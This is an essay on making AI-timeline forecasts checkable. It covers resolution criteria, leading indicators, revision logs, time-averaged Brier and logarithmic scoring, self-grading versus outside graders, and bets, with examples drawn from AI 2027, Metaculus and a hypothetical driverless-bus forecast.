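1. Write the resolution criteria and name the person who will apply them. *AI 2027* predicted that companies would "frequently" update their models after training. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog would give this only a B or B-minus, having taken the word to mean daily or weekly. The rules in Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2024) leave the final decision to the forecasting site's staff. They also settle results from data as first published, so later corrections to the data can't reopen a question.
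2. State any conditions, and define them as carefully as the milestone. In the discussion under Barnett and Besiroglu's *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, one person wanted to cancel the bet if the major AI laboratories deliberately slowed down. Someone asked whether OpenAI had already done so by testing GPT-4 for months before releasing it, and the person who had proposed the condition wasn't sure.
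3. Give probabilities for several fixed years, and for "never".
4. List leading indicators, with an expected value and a range for each. A Redwood Research post reports that AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, when its author had expected about 4 times. The author could log this as an error because the expectation was on record. A range would have shown how big a surprise it was.
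5. Say how far each possible result would move the forecast.
6. Save a dated copy that nobody will edit. Each of the three authors of the August 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues has a forecast on the model's website, at an address that includes the date.
7. Set the date of the next revision and keep to it, even if the entry reads "no change". In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues tentatively planned quarterly updates, but the next one came in August because other publications had taken up their time. That is understandable, but a forecaster with no fixed date can wait for helpful news. Extra revisions after big news are fine if the forecaster names the news.
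8. Log each change with its cause and its effect on the probabilities, keeping new evidence apart from repairs to the model and changes of definition.
9. If the target changes, open a new series and continue the old one until it resolves.

The log should also record any evidence the forecaster had not listed in advance, such as Kokotajlo's impression of Opus 4.6, and how much of the change it accounts for. Readers can then see how much of the revision the forecaster had prepared for.

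### A sample entry

The driverless bus forecast might look like this if the forecaster published it in full.

| Item | Version 1, 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Milestone | A city runs its whole bus network for 30 days in a row without human drivers |
| City | At least 200,000 residents at its latest census |
| Whole network | Every route in the public timetable on the first of the 30 days |
| Driver | Anyone, on board or elsewhere, whose job includes steering or braking. An attendant with a brake pedal counts |
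| Interruptions | A storm closure of up to 24 hours doesn't restart the count |
| Arrival date | The thirtieth day |
| Evidence | The transport authority's operating records, as first published |
| Who decides | A named retired transport inspector with no money on the result, or a named deputy |
| Conditions | None. If governments ban driverless buses, the forecast still counts |
| Forecast | 23% by the end of 2028, 45% by 2030, 60% by 2032, 75% by 2035; 5% never |
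| Indicator: week-long trial on one line, January 2027 | 38% chance of success. Success triples the odds of arrival by the end of 2030, and failure halves them |
| Indicator: human interventions per 1,000 km in the best public fleet data, June 2027 | 70% chance of a figure from 1 to 4, which changes nothing. Below 1 doubles the odds, and above 4 halves them |
| If both indicators are good | Multiply the odds by 4 instead of 6, because the same software is behind both |
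| Next revision | 1 July 2027, then every six months |

Readers can already check that the published 45% is consistent with the forecasts that would follow each trial result. The forecast would be 71% after a success and 29% after a failure, and the average of these, weighted by the chance of each result, is 45%.

The row about both indicators matters because forecasters otherwise tend to count related evidence twice. That row is a judgement, but the forecaster made it before knowing whether it would help.

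### The first revision

By 1 July 2027 the trial has succeeded, the best fleet needs 2.6 interventions per 1,000 km, and no city has reached the milestone. The forecaster has also found a mistake in version 1, which counted one city's order for 400 driverless buses twice. The log shows the forecast after each change.

| Change | Cause | By 2028 | By 2030 | By 2032 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
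| Version 1 | | 23% | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| Trial succeeded | New observation, listed in advance | 36% | 71% | 79% | 87% |
| 2.6 interventions | New observation, listed in advance | 36% | 71% | 79% | 87% |
| Half a year without arrival | Time passed | 32% | 69% | 78% | 86% |
| Order counted twice | Corrected error | 29% | 66% | 76% | 85% |

Version 2 therefore gives a 66% probability that the milestone is reached by the end of 2030, and the median moves from 2031 to early 2030. Anyone with the full table from version 1 can reproduce every line except the last, which is the forecaster's judgement. The half-year of waiting removes half of the probability for 2027.

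The forecaster now also thinks that thirty days is too easy, since a city could choose a dry month and put its best engineers on call. The forecaster therefore opens a new series for a full year without drivers, at 5% by 2028, 42% by 2030, 62% by 2032 and 77% by 2035. The thirty-day series stays open, and the inspector will still judge version 1 on its original terms. Because the forecaster published both series on the same day, readers can see that the harder target, not bad news about buses, lowers the 2030 figure by 24 points.

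### Scoring a forecast that changed along the way

The usual measure of accuracy for a probability is the *Brier score*, the squared distance between the forecast and what happened. Good Judgment Open adds up the squares for every possible answer. On a yes/no question, if *p* is the forecast chance of "yes" and *o* is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", this comes to

*Brier score = (p − o)² + ((1 − p) − (1 − o))² = 2(p − o)²*

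A forecast of 70% for something that happens scores 2 × 0.3² = 0.18. Lower is better, and the scale runs from 0 to 2.

A revised forecast has several values of *p*, and scoring only the last one rewards people for correcting themselves once the answer is almost known. The standard remedy is to score the forecast that stood on each day and average the daily scores. Suppose the network doesn't arrive by the end of 2030, and three people had forecasts on that question for all 48 months.

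| Forecasts of arrival by the end of 2030 | Last forecast only | Average over 48 months |
|---|---|---|
| 80% for 44 months, then 5% for 4 | 0.005 | 1.17 |
| 40% for 24 months, then 20% for 24 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 80% throughout | 1.28 | 1.28 |

If you score only the last forecast, the person who was badly wrong for almost four years comes out best. With the average, that person scores close to the one who never changed their forecast. The correction still improves the average a little, as it should, and would have improved it much more two years earlier. Good Judgment Open carries each forecast forward until the forecaster replaces it, and doesn't let anyone delete a forecast or withdraw from a question.

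A score averaged over time measures how well the forecaster kept a forecast current, not how good the original was. To judge what the forecaster first told the public, a reader should also score version 1 as if nobody had revised it.

Scoring a forecast at several fixed years gives some credit for being close. If the network arrives in mid-2031, version 1 scores 0.11 for 2028, 0.41 for 2030, 0.32 for 2032 and 0.13 for 2035, an average of 0.24. Someone who gave 90%, 97%, 98% and 99% for the same years would average 0.88, a worse score, even though they were right that driverless networks would come.

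### When the milestone arrives early

A question about a milestone usually closes as soon as the milestone arrives, and this can distort a forecaster's average score. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, examined the scoring rule that Good Judgment Open and several related sites used at the time. The rule averaged a forecaster's scores only up to the day the question closed.

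Their example is an event with a 10% chance of happening in two weeks. Otherwise, it won't happen at all and the question closes after a year. If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who reports *p* for those two weeks and zero afterwards should expect a score proportional to

*0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²*

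This is lowest when *p* is about 74%, so under the rule, someone who believed 10% would get the best expected score by reporting about 74%. Sempere and Lawsen don't think forecasters were exploiting this on purpose, but they give the example of a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the early forecasts were much too high, as you would expect from the flaw.

The solution is to fix each day's weight in advance and score the days after an early arrival as zero. The first two weeks then count for 2/52 whatever happens, and the best report is 10%.

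Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over a question's full planned duration, counting the days after an early resolution as zeros. Its *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a question about whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. The question can resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only at the end, so without the zeros people could raise their scores by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. The drawback is that a forecaster who correctly predicted an early landing gets a disappointingly small score.

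Metaculus uses a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. The simplest version is *100 × (1 + log₂ q)*, where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better and 50% earns zero. In the site's example, a question stays open for five days and resolves "yes". A forecaster starts on the second day with 40%, then moves to 70% on the third and 80% on the fifth. The daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, an average of 27. Metaculus says it averages over time because that encourages people to update.

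The logarithm matters for unlikely events. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 1.96 and 2.00. The second person's logarithmic score is far worse, which is useful when the unlikely event is the one people most need to hear about. On date questions, Metaculus scores how much probability the forecaster placed around the actual date. If the milestone comes after the last date in the question's range, Metaculus scores the chance the forecaster gave to "later" as a yes/no forecast.

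### Scoring before the milestone arrives

Readers can learn something about the bus forecast before 2031. When 2028 ends without a network, the 23% from version 1 scores 0.11, and a rival's 60% scores 0.72. The first forecaster gave this outcome a 77% chance and the rival gave it 40%, so the odds that the first forecaster has the better view should almost double.

On the last day of 2027, readers will be able to score forecasts of a superhuman coder in the same way. The *AI 2027* authors originally put the chance of one arriving by then at between about 20% and nearly 50%. If none has arrived, the lowest and highest of those forecasts will score about 0.08 and 0.5. If one has, they will score about 1.28 and 0.5.

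But questions about dates that have already passed favour whoever expected the milestone latest. Until the milestone is reached, the answer is always "not yet", so someone who gives it a 0% chance each year gets a perfect score until the year it arrives, when their forecast is completely wrong. Indicators can correct for this because they can turn out better or worse than expected.

The clearest example in the AI 2027 record counts against the forecasters. Their most aggressive August model had given less than a 4% chance to the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report in November. If that inference is right, a 4% forecast scores 1.84, where 2 is the worst possible score, though METR's wide range makes this provisional. The group could look up the old figure because it had kept the August model, and it reported the result itself.

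Readers can score the details of a scenario only if each one has a probability. Lifland told AXRP that the team had to choose many specifics it considered unlikely. For example, he recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the goals its fictional AI develops. If a scenario contains twenty details at 15% each, three should come true on average, so seventeen misses would match the forecast.

### Forecasters who grade themselves

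Forecasters are the easiest people to ask to grade their forecasts, because they know what they meant and often have the best data. The AI 2027 team graded its own scenario, and the State of AI Report team grades its own predictions. Each annual edition of the report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. Of the 69 made from 2018 to 2025, the team counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It never edits the wording after publication and prints a reason for every verdict.

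That is a much better record than most commentators keep, but it also shows that self-grading is weakest on partial hits, which the team itself advises readers to treat with suspicion. The overall success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if each partial hit earns half a point. The difference is much larger for the 2025 predictions, which the team graded as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Their success rate rises from 20% to 45% when partial hits earn half a point.

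The predictions also came without probabilities. The team argues that most of them were unlikely events, so getting half right is better than it sounds. That could well be true, but readers can't check it. With the same 33 hits out of 69, a forecaster who gave each prediction a 50% chance would have been well calibrated, while one who gave each a 90% chance would have been badly overconfident.

The team held its predictions to their original dates. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this as a miss in 2019 and did not change the score later, although chips had become central to American export controls by 2022.

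### Outside graders

An outsider has less reason than the forecaster to score a forecast generously, but usually has to decide after the fact what the forecaster meant. One tracker follows 53 predictions from *AI 2027*. Its owner, who is based in Hamburg and works on AI adoption, has no connection with the authors. Each prediction has its own page with evidence for and against it and a history of changes. AI agents collect the evidence every week, and the owner approves any change of status. These were the totals in a 2026 summary.

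| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The tracker's owner adds up the first three rows and reports that 51% of predictions are confirmed, ahead or on track. Only 26% are confirmed. If predictions that are emerging or not yet testable are left out, the share that is confirmed, ahead or on track rises to 87%. All three figures are correct, so a single percentage from such a table means little unless its denominator is also given.

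A larger problem is that none of the six levels is "wrong". The tracker's owner describes the scenario's missed mid-2025 target for SWE-bench Verified as running behind, but a prediction has failed if it hasn't come true by its date. "On track" has the opposite fault, because it is the grader's own forecast that a prediction will come true and shouldn't count as a success yet. The tracker's pages of evidence are more useful than its totals.

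*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. By mid-2026, the owner of a two-year scorecard of the essay had marked three of eight predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly available AI models would fade while secret methods gave America a lasting lead. The scorecard's owner judged that open models were only three to six months behind the best.

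The verdict depends on how one reads the claim. Aschenbrenner could reply that the best models are still secret, and one commenter thought it was not a clear miss. The scorecard's owner had prepared for such objections by explaining why they chose their reading, which was how a careful reader in 2024 would have understood the claim. The owner also published what would reverse the verdict, a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. Forecasters seldom explain in this much detail how to judge their own predictions.

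Graders can also replace a claim with one that is easier to measure. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers eleven prominent predictions, of which five had come due by September and one had come true. One miss is the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, which he gave along with advice to stop training radiologists. The site graded the prediction by whether the number of radiologists had fallen, and it had risen. That makes his advice look poor, but his prediction was about who reads scans better. Two AI models independently checked the verdict and agreed with it, but their agreement doesn't help if the criterion is wrong. The site also chooses the "loudest" predictions, so its one hit in five doesn't show how accurate AI forecasts are in general.

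Outside reviewers can be more lenient than forecasters scoring themselves. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, which it called "weeks, not months" behind. The scenario started in April, so a one-month delay over about six months means that progress was roughly 0.8 times as fast as predicted. The scenario writers' own figure for 2025, based on different measures, was 0.65.

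Many of these mistakes are easy to prevent. The blog Second Thoughts misread the 17% score for AI's help with research, and added two corrections after Kokotajlo and Lifland explained how they had calculated it. Its writer regretted not contacting them before publishing. An outside grader should send the forecaster a draft, publish any disagreement and make the final decision on the score.

### Bets

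A bet forces both sides to agree on criteria before the result is known, and the loser has to pay. In April 2022 the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who thought others were expecting AGI much too soon, bet that no more than one of seven events would happen by the start of 2026. The events included high scores on three benchmarks, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a robot that could handle dishes as fast as a person. They wrote detailed rules for each event. If there was a dispute over whether a dish robot qualified, they would email the research's first author to ask.

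Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, two years before the deadline. Barnett thought the real mistake had been the criteria. One of them was a score of 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems known for being difficult. He downloaded the problems only after an AI model did unexpectedly well on them, and he estimated that about 80% needed only routine calculation.

The bet therefore settled a question that neither side cared much about. A reader told Barnett and Besiroglu that losing so early should move their date for AGI to the late 2020s. Over a two-year period, Barnett had moved his median date for AI that radically changes human life from about 2070 to 2047. He left it there because he had always expected a long gap between good benchmark scores and a changed economy. His position is consistent, but it would have been stronger if he had published, before the bet,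 how far losing would move his date.

A bet can also be decided by an event that has little to do with the question it was meant to settle. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not the critic Gary Marcus) defined a crash by the revenues of three companies. Marcus put his chance of losing at about 4%, mostly because one of the companies might collapse through fraud or internal turmoil. If that happened, he would have to pay, even though nobody would have learned much about the AI market.

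The odds of a bet are also limited evidence of what the bettor believes. Barnett took a second bet, on 2030, although he thought he would probably lose it. He risked $500 to win $1,500, so a 25% chance of winning was enough to break even on average.

Betting money is a particularly poor way to measure the beliefs of people who expect AI to upend the world, since their winnings may be worthless to them by the time they collect. One solution is to pay them first. Kokotajlo accepted $1,000 and agreed to pay back $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if there was no AGI in 2030. Ignoring interest, that is a good deal for anyone who puts the chance of AGI by then above about 9%, so accepting it doesn't show whether someone's estimate is 15% or 90%. The two sides named an arbiter and left the definition of AGI largely to his discretion.

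Forecasters can also limit disputes by borrowing resolution criteria. *A bet for Samo Burja* offered $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years, and proposed using a Metaculus question to settle the bet. The offer makes financial sense only for someone at least 91% confident, though the bettor may have accepted an expected loss to make a point.

### When the indicators come true and the forecast doesn't

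Publishing precise indicators also carries a risk, because forecasters can earn a reputation for accuracy from a series of early correct predictions that have little to do with the milestone.

A well-known 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would become transformative from the growth of spending, the price of computing hardware and the rate at which better algorithms reduce the computing power needed. A review that a reader quoted under Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading found her nearly right about spending and hardware prices. But she had expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and the review put the true rate at about 200%. Over five years, the first rate makes computing power go 3.7 times as far and the second 243 times. This error, together with some smaller ones in the same direction, was enough to ruin the estimate. A scorecard that gave one point for each input would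 still have shown two out of three.

Before publishing, a forecaster can vary each input within its plausible range and see how far the forecast date moves. The inputs that move it by years belong at the top of the list of indicators, even if they are harder to measure than a benchmark score.

The forecaster should also ask what someone with the opposite view would predict for the same indicator. If both sides give rising revenues in 2026 an 80% chance, for example, the odds multiplier is 1, and the forecaster should write that number beside the indicator. The indicator can stay on the list as a check on the forecaster's general knowledge of the industry, but a correct prediction shouldn't make anyone more confident of the date.
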